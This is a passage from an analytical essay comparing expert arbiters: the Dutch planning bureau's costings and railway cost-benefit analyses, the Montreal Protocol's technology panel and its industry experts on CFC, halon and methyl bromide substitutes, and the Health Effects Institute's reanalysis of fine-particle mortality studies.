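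A guideline now sets the rate at 5 per cent for everyone. The port's gain falls to about €380 million and the villages' loss to about €80 million. They still disagree about whether to build, but both can calculate that the line breaks even at about 22 million tonnes a year, so they can argue about whether traffic will reach that level. If they also accept an independent forecast of 25 million tonnes, both calculate a gain of about €150 million. The villages can then reply that the line will cost 20 per cent more than planned, which would turn the gain into a loss of about €50 million, or that nobody has counted the noise. The port can reply that a good railway will attract companies. The calculation also does not show whether the billion would do more good elsewhere.

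Different institutes began to reach similar conclusions. *Cost benefit analysis of high speed rail infrastructure* (2000) followed the guideline and found a fast line from Utrecht to the German border apparently unprofitable, because passengers would save little time. Researchers from NEI and a university found that the benefits of a rail link to Antwerp did not cover the extra costs, and CPB agreed in a review described in its *Second opinion kosten-batenanalyse spoorverbinding Rotterdam-België*. Indirect effects remained contentious and were the subject of a 2002 conference, whose proceedings CPB published as *Twee jaar ervaring met OEEI* (2003).

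Eijgenraam and colleagues wrote of a "broad consensus among research institutes", but research institutes can agree while a port and its neighbours do not. In a chapter on the Betuwe decision, the transport scholar Bert van Wee quotes an explanation for bad projects: when the state pays for a project that benefits one region or group, the beneficiaries have no incentive to prefer the option that is best for society. Guidelines do not remove this problem.

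### What a standing arbiter leaves out

Critics of the manifesto costings complain that one model's assumptions come to be treated as facts in politics. *Politieke partijen zwelgen in de schijnwerkelijkheid van het Centraal Planbureau* (Jaspers, 2025) describes Frans Timmermans, then leader of the alliance of Labour and the Greens, telling television viewers that the conservative-liberal VVD would push more than 150,000 people into poverty while his own party would lift 170,000 out of it. The numbers came from the bureau but were presented without its warnings about uncertainty.

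*De zwakke rekenmeesters van het CPB helpen GroenLinks-PvdA en benadelen JA21*, published in Wynia's Week, objects that CPB assumes the same underlying growth trend for all parties, whatever their plans would do to the economy. It argues that plans that would help business therefore get too little credit. The objection has some force, because CPB describes effects on research and the investment climate only in words. But CPB does estimate how each party's plans would change the supply of labour, and it uses the result in its model of the economy.

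Parties can also write their plans to score well. CPB acknowledges that some add or drop measures after seeing the first results, to get the effect they want. It regards this as a benefit, because a party may discover before the election that a measure would do something it never intended. That defence is weak when a party changes its plan only to improve its score, and voters cannot tell when this happens because the exchanges are confidential.

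Topics the bureau cannot model get less attention. The 2025 analysis of the investment climate leaves out the rule of law, the speed of permits and congestion on the electricity grid, all of which the bureau considers important. The bureau has tried to compensate by adding climate, nitrogen pollution, unpaid work and access to health care, often with a verbal judgement or an arrow instead of a number.

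The bureau's models put new ideas at a disadvantage, because most are fitted to past data and they work best for modest changes to existing policy. In 2025 the bureau declined to cost some complex measures that it had never examined, and sometimes agreed on a simpler version with the party. A party that wants to redesign the tax system therefore gets a less certain answer than one that wants to change a rate by a percentage point. The 2025 edition did not include AI among the themes it used to compare parties, and models fitted to past data would be weakest at estimating the effects of a rapid change in how people work.

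Bos argues that the arrangement depends on a clear line between the bureau's work and the parties' work, but admits that welfare theory gives little guidance on where to draw it. The Betuwe dispute suggests that a permanent arbiter narrows debate most when nobody competent checks its work. Muller could check CPB's work because the bureau had published its reasoning, and it corrected itself within months. The staged railway was also the bureau's own idea, at a time when ministries did not want to hear new options.

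### Does it need coalition politics?

Lezerij reported that ten of the 27 parties standing in October 2025 had their plans costed, including the VVD, the liberal D66, the Christian Democrats and the alliance of Labour and the Greens. Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom, then the largest in the lower house, did not take part, nor did the Socialist Party, the Party for the Animals, DENK or Forum for Democracy. Together these five held 51 of the 150 seats. Voters did not obviously punish them for staying out, and Wilders's party won 26 seats, as many as D66.

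Parties that don't have their plans costed are at a disadvantage in the negotiations that follow. *Coalitieradar belastingen* (Baarsma, Jakma and van der Maas, 2025), which compared tax plans for the consultancy PwC, covered only parties that were likely to join the talks and had a CPB costing. No Dutch party wins a majority alone, so parties that campaigned against each other in October may have to write a budget together by the new year. Public spending would have risen by €49.4 billion by 2030 under D66's plan and by €20.6 billion under the VVD's. The two formed a coalition with the Christian Democrats, and the three parties asked CPB and PBL, the state's environmental planning bureau, to analyse their agreement jointly. The analysis was published as *Analyse coalitieakkoord 2026-2030* (2026). Members of parliament then asked questions about the results, and the answers in a Tweede Kamer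 document show how closely CPB keeps to what parties submit. When asked what a full tax on capital gains would cost, it replied that it had made no estimate.

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, founded in 2010, has similar skills but a much narrower role. It forecasts the economy and public finances independently of ministers, but the law forbids it to estimate the effects of any policy other than the government's. In 2013 the Labour opposition asked for the office to audit Labour's manifesto, but the Conservative-led government refused. British elections usually give one party a majority, so the winner seldom has to reconcile its figures with a rival's.

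The contrast suggests that Dutch parties submit to the costing largely because they expect to need each other afterwards. A shared discount rate for railways probably depends less on coalitions, since ministries and researchers can adopt one without asking the parties. Time may matter as much as politics, since the employers who distrusted Tinbergen's bureau in 1945 began to bargain from its forecasts only after years of working with its economists on the same council.

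## Substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals: assessment by industry's own experts

Dutch ministers protected their planning bureau by barring companies from paying for its studies. Governments trying to save the ozone layer did nearly the opposite and asked engineers from the affected industries to write the assessments.

The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, were destroying it. A year later the US Environmental Protection Agency and the CFC and aerosol industry each published a study of the costs and benefits of controlling CFCs. The studies reached opposite conclusions, according to TEAP (2007), a history by the expert panel that later took over such questions.

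In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve the production and use of the main CFCs and to freeze the production and use of halons, related gases used to put out fires. They also agreed to review these limits at least every four years with the help of expert panels. One panel assesses the atmosphere, another assesses the effects of ultraviolet radiation, and a third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), assesses what can replace the chemicals.

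### What governments ask the panel

Governments need to know which uses of a chemical they can end, what would replace it, how soon and at what cost. In 1990, for example, they asked the panel for the earliest feasible dates for reducing and then ending use of methyl chloroform, an industrial solvent. They also wanted to know how substitutes for controlled chemicals compared in toxicity, flammability and energy efficiency.

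Suitable substitutes differ by use, since a gas that works in a refrigerator may be useless in an asthma inhaler. The panel therefore works through a committee for each sector. After 1990 there were five, for aerosols, foams, halons, refrigeration and solvents, and in 1993 governments added one for methyl bromide, a pesticide (UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports* (1999)).

Governments nominate the panel's members, and a meeting of all the treaty's countries appoints them for up to four years. The committees' co-chairs then choose most of the other experts. Under the rules in the UN Environment Programme's *TEAP Primer*, an introduction for new delegates, members serve as individuals and take no instructions from a government, company or campaign group. The committees write their reports by consensus but must reflect minority views. They admit no observers and keep drafts confidential, although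 anyone can send them information or comment on a finished report.

The panel sends each committee's report to governments with its own comments, and it may correct only factual and editorial errors. Unlike the IPCC, it does not need governments to approve the text or the summary. In return, the panel does not recommend policy, and governments can ignore its advice.

By early 2007 more than 900 experts from about 65 countries had taken part, about 47 per cent of them from industry. Employers or sponsors pay the members, while the treaty's trust fund covers travel for those from poorer countries. The panel valued the donated time and travel at $2.6 million a year. Companies that lend engineers for several weeks each year presumably expect some benefit in return.

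### Why the CFC makers' knowledge helped

Much of the evidence on substitutes existed only inside companies. Mostafa Tolba, who then ran the UN Environment Programme, let the technology panel recruit from industry so that it could consider new methods before anyone had described them in a journal. An engineer who had tried a new solvent on a production line knew whether it left residue on the parts, which an academic might not learn for years.

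In 1989 and 1990 the organisers barred employees of companies that made CFCs from the panel and its committees, but allowed employees of companies that used them. A refrigerator maker, for example, wanted a fluid that worked and had little reason to care who sold it. In 1989 the experts concluded that by 2000 countries could cut the five controlled CFCs by at least 95 per cent, almost twice the reduction the treaty required. Governments tightened the limits the next year. The panel admitted employees of CFC makers once their companies supported further cuts and had turned to developing substitutes.

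By the late 1980s, CFC makers could profit from a ban. Two of the largest, the American firm DuPont and Britain's ICI, had stopped their research on substitutes in 1981 because of the cost, when regulation looked unlikely. By 1988 DuPont was patenting replacements and offering to end its remaining CFC production by 2000. Large firms could also bear the cost of the change better than small competitors. A fixed deadline guaranteed them a market for substitutes, which gave them a reason to stay in the assessment process. Biotechnology companies, by contrast, later withdrew from an assessment of world farming.

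Competition also made false claims risky. If a manufacturer told a committee that no substitute would work in its product, a member from a rival firm or another country could reply that one was already working in theirs. Other members could test such claims by checking, for example, whether a refrigerator kept food cold at a reasonable cost.

These incentives had a drawback, because an expert whose employer sells replacement gases has little reason to ask whether customers could manage without one. Many of the first replacements were hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which also destroy ozone, though at 2 to 10 per cent of the rate of CFCs. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) do not deplete ozone but strongly warm the climate, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those as well. The use of these gases does not prove that the panel favoured them, since they were often the substitutes closest to the market.

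The panel was also less neutral than its rules suggest. In its 2007 history, it described the members' shared interest as ending the use of ozone-depleting chemicals, and defined a conflict of interest as working against that goal or promoting an employer's interests. Members called themselves the Ozone Clan. Anyone who doubted the need for a ban would have found few allies among them. The panel could be fair about substitutes because governments had already agreed that a ban was needed.

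### Halons: ending production without a perfect substitute

Halons were a harder test than CFCs because no other gas matched them. In 1989 the halons committee could not agree that a complete phase-out was possible and settled on a cut of 60 per cent, which users could achieve by handling the gas more carefully. Yet industrialised countries stopped producing halons in 1994, before they stopped producing CFCs, and developing countries followed in 2010.

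They could do this because fires consumed only a small part of the halon that users bought. Suppose a country's fire-protection systems hold 1,000 tonnes and owners buy 100 tonnes a year to replace what escapes. Tests and training release 60 tonnes, leaks and false alarms 25, and real fires 15. If fire services stop testing and training with halon, the loss falls to 40 tonnes. If better maintenance then cuts leaks and false alarms from 25 tonnes to 10, the loss falls to 25. Dealers also recover and resell 30 tonnes a year from scrapped systems, so the country no longer needs new halon, even though nobody has invented an equal substitute. But its stock shrinks by 25 tonnes a year and will last about 40 years.

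Some committee members could make these changes themselves. Gary Taylor, a co-chair, also chaired the international fire-protection bodies that could stop testing and training with halon and approve alternatives. He could therefore carry out the advice he wrote, though holding both roles could have been a conflict of interest.

From 1992 governments could exempt a use of halons or CFCs only if it was "essential", meaning that it had no feasible alternative and was either necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society. The halons committee advised against the first two requests for halon. Governments refused both and have received no more since, according to TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026).

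The committee, now called the fire suppression committee, still tracks the remaining stock of halon 1301 because new airliners need it. In 2026 the committee estimated that the gas will run out in 2035, give or take four years. Outsiders can check part of the calculation against atmospheric scientists' measurements of halon 1301 in the air. The committee's emissions estimates have matched those measurements well through 2024. If its members had understated the losses, the extra gas would probably have shown up in the measurements.

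### Methyl bromide: an industry with nothing else to sell

Farmers inject methyl bromide into the soil before planting to kill pests, weeds and diseases. Exporters use it to treat grain, timber and other goods. In 1991 the United States used about 25,000 tonnes, almost 40 per cent of the world total, and half of this went to tomatoes in Florida and strawberries in California. Bromine destroys ozone much more efficiently than chlorine, so cutting methyl bromide promised a quick benefit. Governments brought it under the treaty in 1992.

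The new committee had 65 members, including employees of companies that made methyl bromide. Unlike the CFC makers, these companies had no plans to sell a replacement. They and many users pressed the committee to conclude that no alternatives existed. The 1994 report was vague in places but found practical alternatives for more than 90 per cent of 1991 use. Manufacturers and users attacked it as soon as it came out.

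A year later the committee recorded that most members thought countries could halve production by 2001. Of the rest, some thought countries could end production by then, and others thought they could cut it by only a few per cent. Governments could see how far apart the experts were, but the range was so wide that each government could find support for the policy it already preferred.

In 1997 governments agreed to phase out methyl bromide by 2005 in industrialised countries and by 2015 in developing ones. They allowed exemptions for "critical" uses under an easier test than the one for CFCs and halons, one that did not require growers to show that society needed the product. The government requesting an exemption had to determine that losing the chemical would cause a "significant market disruption", which it judged itself, and that growers had no feasible alternative suited to their crops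 and circumstances.

A government submits its growers' request by 24 January, and the committee publishes a first recommendation around May. Governments discuss it in June or July, and the committee revises its advice using further information from the applicant. All the treaty's countries decide on the request at the end of the year.

In 1998 the committee reported that alternatives existed for 95 per cent of uses, and in 2003 it found workable alternatives for strawberries and tomatoes. The US government relied instead on trials at particular American sites and on an economic analysis from the University of California, Davis, partly funded by the California Strawberry Commission. Other economists calculated that the final cost to growers would be a fraction of the figure in the American request. When governments hesitated in November 2003, the US delegation warned that a refusal could break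 up the "fragile coalition" that supported the treaty at home.

The other governments gave way and allowed almost 10,000 tonnes for American strawberries and tomatoes in 2005, the year the phase-out was supposed to be complete. This was nearly 40 per cent of what the whole country had used in 1991. American exemptions still exceeded 5,000 tonnes in 2007, compared with about 700 for the European Union, and by 2009 the United States held more than 90 per cent of the world total.

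Critics argue that a small group of users with a great deal at stake slowed the phase-out. Each strawberry grower stood to lose money and feared competition from China, while the harm from a thinner ozone layer was spread over everyone on earth. Environmental groups had much less influence on the decisions than farm organisations did. The critics also argue that the new test moved the debate from the general welfare to the profits of particular growers, and that some experts' ties to the industry gave both sides a reason to dismiss the committee.

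### The panel's defence

In its 2007 history the panel answered the charge of bias with a record that outsiders can check. With one exception, a Russian request concerning inhalers, it had never recommended a larger exemption than a government had asked for or than the treaty's countries then granted. Governments therefore gave growers at least as much methyl bromide as the experts advised, which suggests that the growers' main success was with governments. However, the panel had to apply the easier test, so it could have recommended too much without breaking any rule.

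The panel had also tried to reform the committee in the mid-1990s, when it recommended a smaller membership and asked for a check on whether members' companies sold alternatives. Jonathan Banks, a former co-chair, later wrote that "aggressive business interests" had tried to dominate the debate and that governments had supported a restructuring to restore objectivity. The panel said it had more trouble enforcing its code of conduct with government employees and their paid consultants than with people from industry. This fits the case of the American exemptions, where the government argued on the growers' behalf.

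Countries last requested a critical use in 2025, twenty years after the deadline for industrialised countries, and made no requests in 2026. Over 30 years the world has ended the use of about 62,000 tonnes.

Since 1992, a separate exemption from the controls has covered methyl bromide used for quarantine or to treat goods shortly before shipment. Governments reported using about 8,000 tonnes for these purposes in 2024. The committee thinks that feasible alternatives could replace about 35 per cent of this use. It also reports that the amount of methyl bromide in the air has stopped falling. Governments have known for years that alternatives exist, so better advice alone seems unlikely to end the exemption.

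### What members must disclose

In 2012 governments adopted a detailed code on conflicts of interest. Under the code, a conflict is a current interest that a reasonable person would think significantly impairs a member's objectivity or gives someone an unfair advantage. Past interests count only if they could still affect the work. A strong opinion is not a conflict, because the committees are supposed to include people who disagree.

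Members declare their jobs, investments and sources of funding every year, and must report any important change within 30 days. They may withhold information to protect commercial secrets, but must then stay out of all discussions and decisions on the subject. A member with a conflict may have to leave the discussion, or may be allowed to talk but not to help decide. Excluding a panel member from a topic against their will takes a three-quarters vote of the others.

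Anyone can read the declarations online. In those on UNEP's *TEAP Members*, mostly signed in early 2025, three of the committees' co-chairs worked for large companies with an interest in the results:

| Co-chair | Committee | Employer | Employer's business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeshi Eriguchi | Medical and chemicals | AGC | Makes HFCs and several of their substitutes |
| Adam Chattaway | Fire suppression | Collins Aerospace | Makes aircraft fire-suppression systems |
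| Helen Walter-Terrinoni | Foams | Trane Technologies | Makes heating and cooling equipment |

All three employers paid for their employees to participate. Daniel Verdonik, another co-chair of the fire suppression committee, named an industry coalition as one of his funders and listed companies that had recently contributed to it.

The methyl bromide committee now has 16 members, mostly academics, officials and consultants, according to the declarations on UNEP's *Methyl Bromide TOC Members*. Matthew Hall, a consulting expert, works for Draslovka, which makes three fumigants that compete with methyl bromide. His bias is the opposite of that of the manufacturers who sat on the committee in 1994.

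The forms are less consistent than the rules. Hall declares a proprietary interest because his employer makes substances that the committee assesses. Eriguchi's employer also makes such substances, but he declares no proprietary interest, so a reader has to find the connection in his job description. The declarations show members' interests but not who has left a discussion because of a conflict, so an outsider cannot tell how often the rules have kept anyone out of a decision.

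### The panel in 2025 and 2026

In spring 2026 the panel had 21 members, almost half of them from developing countries, and its five committees had about 130 in total. The panel now works mainly on the move away from HFCs. Two of the committees have grown to about 40 people each, twice the intended size, and the panel proposes to reorganise their work around smaller groups.

Recruitment is a bigger worry. Some members can no longer get funding to attend meetings in person, others are retiring, and the workload is heavy for volunteers. TEAP warned in 2026 that finding and keeping experts was becoming critical to its independence. Because the panel cannot pay its members, it has to rely on people whose employers will, often the companies with the most at stake.

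Governments also ask the panel how much money developing countries need to comply. For 2027 to 2029 it estimated between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion, compared with a fund of just under $1 billion for the previous three years. At a meeting in Bangkok in July 2026, Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States asked for more realistic figures based on what countries actually consume. China, Indonesia and others wanted the fund to match the needs that the panel had identified (Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026)). The panel conceded that it was optimistic to assume that all 19 developing countries still outside the HFC agreement would join.

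Despite their dispute, the two sides still seem to have trusted the panel, since they asked the same experts to rework their figures instead of commissioning rival studies. They listed points for a supplementary report to cover, including how to use past spending and how to present the high and low estimates. In 1975, by contrast, the regulator and the industry had each produced their own answer.

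### When a stake helps and when it captures the result

The CFC and methyl bromide committees worked under the same treaty, and both relied on experts with a financial stake in the outcome. Most of the CFC experts' companies could prosper after a ban, and some would prosper because of it. In the methyl bromide committee's early years, the chemical's makers had no alternative product to offer, and many growers expected to lose money. The two cases suggest that interested experts are useful when some of them would gain by exposing a false claim and outsiders can test what they say. Their interests are likely to determine the result when everyone who holds the evidence would lose from the same answer, especially if the rules treat those losses as a reason for delay.

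Two cases cannot show how much each condition matters. Farm claims were also harder to test, because soils, pests and weather vary and the results of a trial in one field may not apply in another. The exemption rule was weaker too. Halons show that experts do not always need a profitable substitute if users can cut their consumption cheaply.

Disclosure would not have solved the problem of 1994, because everyone knew which members worked for methyl bromide makers. More members like Hall, whose employers wanted to sell the alternatives, might have helped the committee answer the makers' employees. But rivals can check each other only on questions where their interests differ. If every company represented on the committee sells some kind of gas, none gains by pointing out that a customer could do without gas.

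## Air pollution and deaths: a reanalysis paid for by regulator and industry

In 1997, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set its first limits on fine particles in outdoor air. These particles are less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across, and many come from burning coal and oil. Two studies had linked them to early death, but American companies could not see the health records behind the studies. They also had no simple test like the one available to the ozone treaty's committees, whose members could check a rival's claim by seeing whether a refrigerator kept food cold. The owners of the records eventually opened them to a team chosen by the Health Effects Institute, a research body that the EPA and vehicle makers fund jointly.

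### Two studies and the demand for their data

Researchers on the Harvard Six Cities study followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years from the mid-1970s and measured the air where they lived. In 1993 they reported that, after allowing for factors such as smoking and age, the death rate in Steubenville, Ohio, was 26 per cent higher than in Portage, Wisconsin, the cleanest of the six cities. They had expected the main danger to be sulphur dioxide, a gas from burning high-sulphur coal, according to the Harvard School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds* (2012).

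The second study used data from a survey that the American Cancer Society had begun for other purposes. The researchers matched air pollution measurements from 154 cities to 552,138 adults living there, whom the society followed from 1982 to 1989. In the 50 cities with fine-particle measurements, the death rate was 17 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted.

The EPA relied partly on these results for its 1997 standard, which it expected to prevent 15,000 early deaths a year. It estimated the cost at $6 billion to $8 billion, while industry spokesmen talked of hundreds of billions. Citizens for a Sound Economy, an industry-backed campaign group, sent protesters in white lab coats to Capitol Hill with signs reading "Harvard, release the data!"

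Harvard refused to release the data because its researchers had promised participants that their personal information would stay private. James Ware, then the school's acting dean, later added that a hostile group would have searched the files for anything to attack. Since federal money had paid for the work, critics had some grounds for objecting to this second reason, which protected the researchers rather than the participants.

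In February 1997 the EPA, under pressure from Congress, urged Harvard to share the data. Two months later Ware offered the Health Effects Institute full access and asked it to organise an independent reanalysis. The American Cancer Society then made the same request.

### An institute with two paymasters

According to the Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000), the institute was founded in 1980 and typically received half its money from the EPA and half from 28 companies that made or sold vehicles and engines. An independent board governed it. One committee of scientists handled the research programme, and a separate committee reviewed the results and published its own commentary alongside them.

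Companies would have dismissed a reanalysis that supported the agency's rule as self-justification if the agency alone had paid for it, and campaigners would have dismissed one that undermined the rule if only companies had paid. Rival studies of CFCs in 1975, one by the same agency and one by industry, had ended in a similar stalemate. A researcher funded by both sides has no single sponsor to please, and the institute can keep both sponsors only if neither thinks the other controls it.

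However, only part of the industry contributed to the joint funding. Vehicle makers paid the companies' half, while some of the largest costs would fall on old coal-fired power plants in the Midwest. An institute that needs both sponsors to renew their funding each year may also have a reason to word its conclusions cautiously.

### Who saw the records

The board appointed nine scientists to oversee the project. It excluded anyone who had worked on the two studies, but did not automatically exclude people who had taken a public position on the new standard. Two of the nine, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published doubts about the evidence. A separate advisory board commented on the plan and early progress. Its nine members included people from General Motors, Mobil, the United Auto Workers, the American Lung Association and the EPA, as well as Frederick Lipfert, another published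 critic.

Thirteen teams applied to do the reanalysis. The overseers treated research meant to advance one side's position on the standard, close ties to the original researchers, and authorship of the EPA's review of the science as conflicts of interest. They chose a mainly Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

In March 1998 everyone involved signed an agreement on the data. Krewski's team would keep the records in a dedicated, secure computing facility and return or destroy its copies at the end. The original researchers kept ownership of their data and could comment on the results, but they took no part in the reanalysis. The institute could publish all the methods and findings. Any owner of sensitive records, including an AI company, could make a similar agreement.

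The institute wrote the summary itself. Neither the EPA nor the companies reviewed the report before publication, so no sponsor could soften it. The sponsor of the Reactor Safety Study, by contrast, had shaped that study's summary.

### What a relative risk of 1.26 means

Both studies reported their results as a relative risk, the death rate in one group divided by the rate in another. Suppose two cities each have 10,000 adults with the same mix of ages. Over ten years 960 people die in the clean city and 1,400 in the polluted one, a ratio of 1.46. But 40 per cent of the adults in the polluted city smoke, compared with 20 per cent in the clean one. In the clean city 8 per cent of non-smokers and 16 per cent of smokers die. In the polluted city 10 per cent of non-smokers and 20 per cent of smokers die. The relative risk is therefore 1.25 among both smokers and non-smokers, and the rest of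 the gap arises because the polluted city has more smokers.

The researchers used a statistical model to adjust for several factors at once in this way, but they could adjust only for factors that somebody had recorded. If people in the polluted city also had worse diets and nobody had asked about food, part of the 1.25 might be due to diet.

The size of the risk also depends on which cities the researchers compare. The gap between the dirtiest and cleanest cities was 18.6 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air in the Harvard study and 24.5 in the Cancer Society study. Both teams used a model in which each extra microgram multiplies the death rate by a constant factor, so 10 extra micrograms raise the death rate by about 13 per cent in the Harvard study and 7 per cent in the Cancer Society study. The headline figures of 26 and 17 per cent make the two results look closer than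 they were.

### The audit

For each study, auditors compared a random sample of 250 questionnaires and 250 death certificates with the computer files. They had decided beforehand to accept an error rate below 5 per cent for each item. In the Harvard sample they found two wrong dates of death and two wrong causes of death. Records of exposure to dust at work disagreed with 14 of the 249 questionnaires they could locate, and records of exposure to fumes with 15, so both error rates were slightly above the limit.

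They also found a programming error that had stopped counting observation time too early for some participants in five of the six cities, which omitted about 1 per cent of the study's total. Correcting it added 14 deaths and 928 person-years (a person-year is one person followed for one year). The air measurements were harder to check because the original database no longer existed. The Harvard researchers had used different rules in different years for rejecting suspect readings, which made little difference except in Topeka, Kansas, where it could shift the average by about 15 per cent.

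The Cancer Society's records were in worse condition. Staff had destroyed the paper forms after microfilming them and had lost other documents when the society moved from New York to Atlanta. Programming errors had left out 7,706 women who used to smoke and 5,421 deaths among women. Restoring them raised the estimated risks slightly. Nobody had kept the raw air measurements, so Krewski's team built a new set from federal databases. For the same 50 cities, the new data gave a relative risk of 1.14, a little below the original.

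The team then repeated the original calculations and got 1.28 for the Harvard study (published as 1.26) and 1.18 for the Cancer Society study (published as 1.17). The auditors found ordinary mistakes rather than the concealment the protesters had suggested, and correcting them did not weaken the result.

### What weakened the link

The second stage tested whether the results depended on the original researchers' choices. The table shows some of the Health Effects Institute's published estimates. The range in brackets is a 95 per cent confidence interval, which indicates how precise the estimate is. If the range includes 1.00, chance alone could explain the result.

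| Study and test | Relative risk of death |
|---|---|
| Harvard: original result | 1.26 (1.08–1.47) |
| Harvard: particle levels allowed to change each year | 1.16 (1.02–1.32) |
| Cancer Society: original result | 1.17 (1.09–1.26) |
| Cancer Society: added measures of exposure at work | 1.15 (1.07–1.24) |
| Cancer Society: added change in the city's population | 1.07 (0.99–1.17) |
| Cancer Society: added sulphur dioxide in the city's air | 1.03 (0.95–1.13) |
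| Cancer Society: people who did not finish high school | 1.35 (1.17–1.56) |
| Cancer Society: people educated beyond high school | 1.06 (0.95–1.17) |

Most of the changes barely affected the results. For example, the team suspected that people in polluted cities might also have dirtier jobs, so it scored every occupation from 0 to 6 for dirtiness. Adding these scores to the analysis left the link between air pollution and deaths almost unchanged.

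Population change mattered much more. Death rates were lower in growing cities, possibly because younger and healthier people move to places with jobs and leave the sick behind. A shrinking steel town could then have both dirty air and a high death rate without the pollution causing all of the excess deaths.

The most awkward finding was that adjusting for sulphur dioxide nearly removed the link between fine particles and deaths in the Cancer Society data. The gas may itself be harmful, or it may be a marker for something else from the same chimneys. The two pollutants tend to rise and fall together, so their effects are hard to separate in a study of cities.

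Neighbouring cities share weather, industries and habits, so data from 50 cities are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. When the team allowed for differences between regions, the relative risk for fine particles was 1.16, with a range from 0.99 to 1.37. The reviewers warned that this method might remove too much, because fine particles spread across whole regions and adjusting for region can remove part of their real effect. A more local pollutant, such as sulphur dioxide, keeps more of its effect after the adjustment.

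Krewski's team concluded that the extra deaths might come from "more than one component of the complex mix of ambient air pollutants". The reviewers agreed and added that no single study of this kind can prove a cause. The institute's four-page summary reported the sulphur dioxide result as well as the successful replication, so people who read only the summary could see both.

### Who accepted it

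The report came out in July 2000, three years after the EPA issued the standard. The institute had planned it to inform the agency's next review, which was expected to lead to decisions in 2002. But companies that had opposed the 1997 rule could fairly complain that the check came after the decision.

Harvard treated the result as a complete victory, and its 2012 account leaves out what the reanalysis found about sulphur dioxide. The vehicle makers kept funding the institute. John Graham, a Harvard specialist in risk analysis who later ran the White House office that reviews regulations, applauded the decision to give the data to the institute. But 15 years later he was still frustrated that the data were not public, because governments around the world were using the findings to make very expensive decisions.

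Graham's complaint shows the limit of a private audit. Krewski's team could assure critics that the files were sound, but other economists and statisticians still could not use them to test their own ideas. While the reanalysis was under way, Senator Richard Shelby had added a sentence to a budget bill that let people seek data from federally funded university research through freedom of information requests. Douglas Dockery, the lead author of the 1993 paper, called this a direct assault on university research, because privately funded studies were exempt. Ware, who had refused to release the data, thought Shelby was right in principle.

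Moolgavkar, who had helped to oversee the project, kept publishing objections. *Chronic Exposure to Fine Particles and Mortality* (Lepeule et al., 2012), a later follow-up of the Harvard participants, lists several of them: the model might not adjust properly for other factors, risk might not rise in a straight line with pollution, and few of the observations came from air as clean as the current standards required. At least among specialists, the argument had narrowed from whether the researchers were hiding their data, which protesters had questioned in 1997, to how the data were analysed.

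The dispute narrowed much less in politics. Scott Pruitt, who became head of the EPA in 2017, revived the charge of "secret science". In January 2021 the agency issued a rule that gave more weight to studies whose data outsiders could obtain and check. A federal judge in Montana struck it down within a month because officials had wrongly treated it as an internal procedural rule. The ruling therefore did not settle how much weight a regulator should give to confidential data.

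### The critics' best argument

Opponents often said that the risks were too small to act on. *The EPA's Fine Particulate Matter (PM2.5) Standards, Lung Disease, and Mortality* (Arnett, 2010) called the relative risks of 1.26 and 1.17 weak and claimed that the standards brought no public health benefit. A small relative risk can still mean many deaths when nearly everyone breathes the pollutant, so its size alone is a poor reason to ignore it. The stronger part of the argument is that a small relative risk is easier to produce by mistake.

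Fox News' *The EPA's Secret Science* gave more specific criticisms. The Cancer Society had collected its data through 70,000 volunteers with no special training. The researchers did not adjust for diet, and adjusting for exercise cut the estimated excess risk by almost 30 per cent, from 18 per cent to 13. The exercise data were also suspect, because they showed no difference in death rates between people who exercised heavily and those who did not exercise at all. Better data might have cut the estimate further.

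A rough calculation shows how common a missing factor would have to be to explain the result. Suppose it doubles a person's risk of dying, and 20 per cent of people in the cleanest city have it. If pollution had no effect, about 40 per cent of people in the dirtiest city would need to have the factor to produce a relative risk of 1.17, even after the researchers had adjusted for smoking and education. Its prevalence would also have to track pollution across the cities in between. It would be hard for an unknown habit to meet these conditions, but the results for sulphur dioxide and population change show that known features of a city can come close.

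Further analysis of the same people could not fully answer this, so evidence from other people matters more. In a 2017 study, eight Harvard-affiliated researchers used records from Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. They again linked fine particles to deaths, even where the air already met the national standard, according to Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates*. Other researchers can get Medicare records much more easily than the Six Cities files, which weakens the charge of secrecy.

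The Health Effects Institute also extended its analysis of the Cancer Society study. The new analysis confirmed the risk and suggested that the effect on deaths from heart disease might be much larger than previously thought, as DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution* (2009) reported. In 2002 researchers found a problem with the statistical model behind most studies of daily pollution and daily deaths, and the institute published revised results for its own 90-city study.

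The evidence that fine particles shorten lives is now much stronger than it was in 1997. It is harder to determine how much harm they do at very low levels and which particles are most harmful, and the 2000 reanalysis could not have settled either question.

### The standard in 2026

By the time the EPA reviewed the standard in 2020, it had lowered the annual limit from 15 micrograms per cubic metre to 12. Its scientific advisers split that year. Some saw substantial uncertainty in the evidence, while others pointed to studies that found harm below the limit. The agency kept the limit at 12. A later group of advisers looked at newer research, and all agreed that the limit should fall. Most wanted 8 to 10 micrograms, and a minority wanted 10 to 11. In 2024 the agency set the limit at 9.

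Industry groups and several states sued. In November 2025 the EPA, now under President Trump, asked the federal appeals court in Washington to cancel the agency's own rule. The agency argued that it had lacked the legal authority to make the rule and should have considered costs (D.C. Circuit, *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency*, 2026). A coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the request. Granting it would have spared the agency the usual process for repealing a rule (Vargas, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, 2026). The court refused on 26 June 2026. Another court has ordered the EPA to decide by 6 February 2027 which areas meet the limit (Jones, *EPA Air Standards and Public Health Risks*, 2026).

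The agency's case for cancelling the rule did not depend on denying that particles kill people. This is only weak evidence of acceptance, because lawyers choose the arguments they expect to win.

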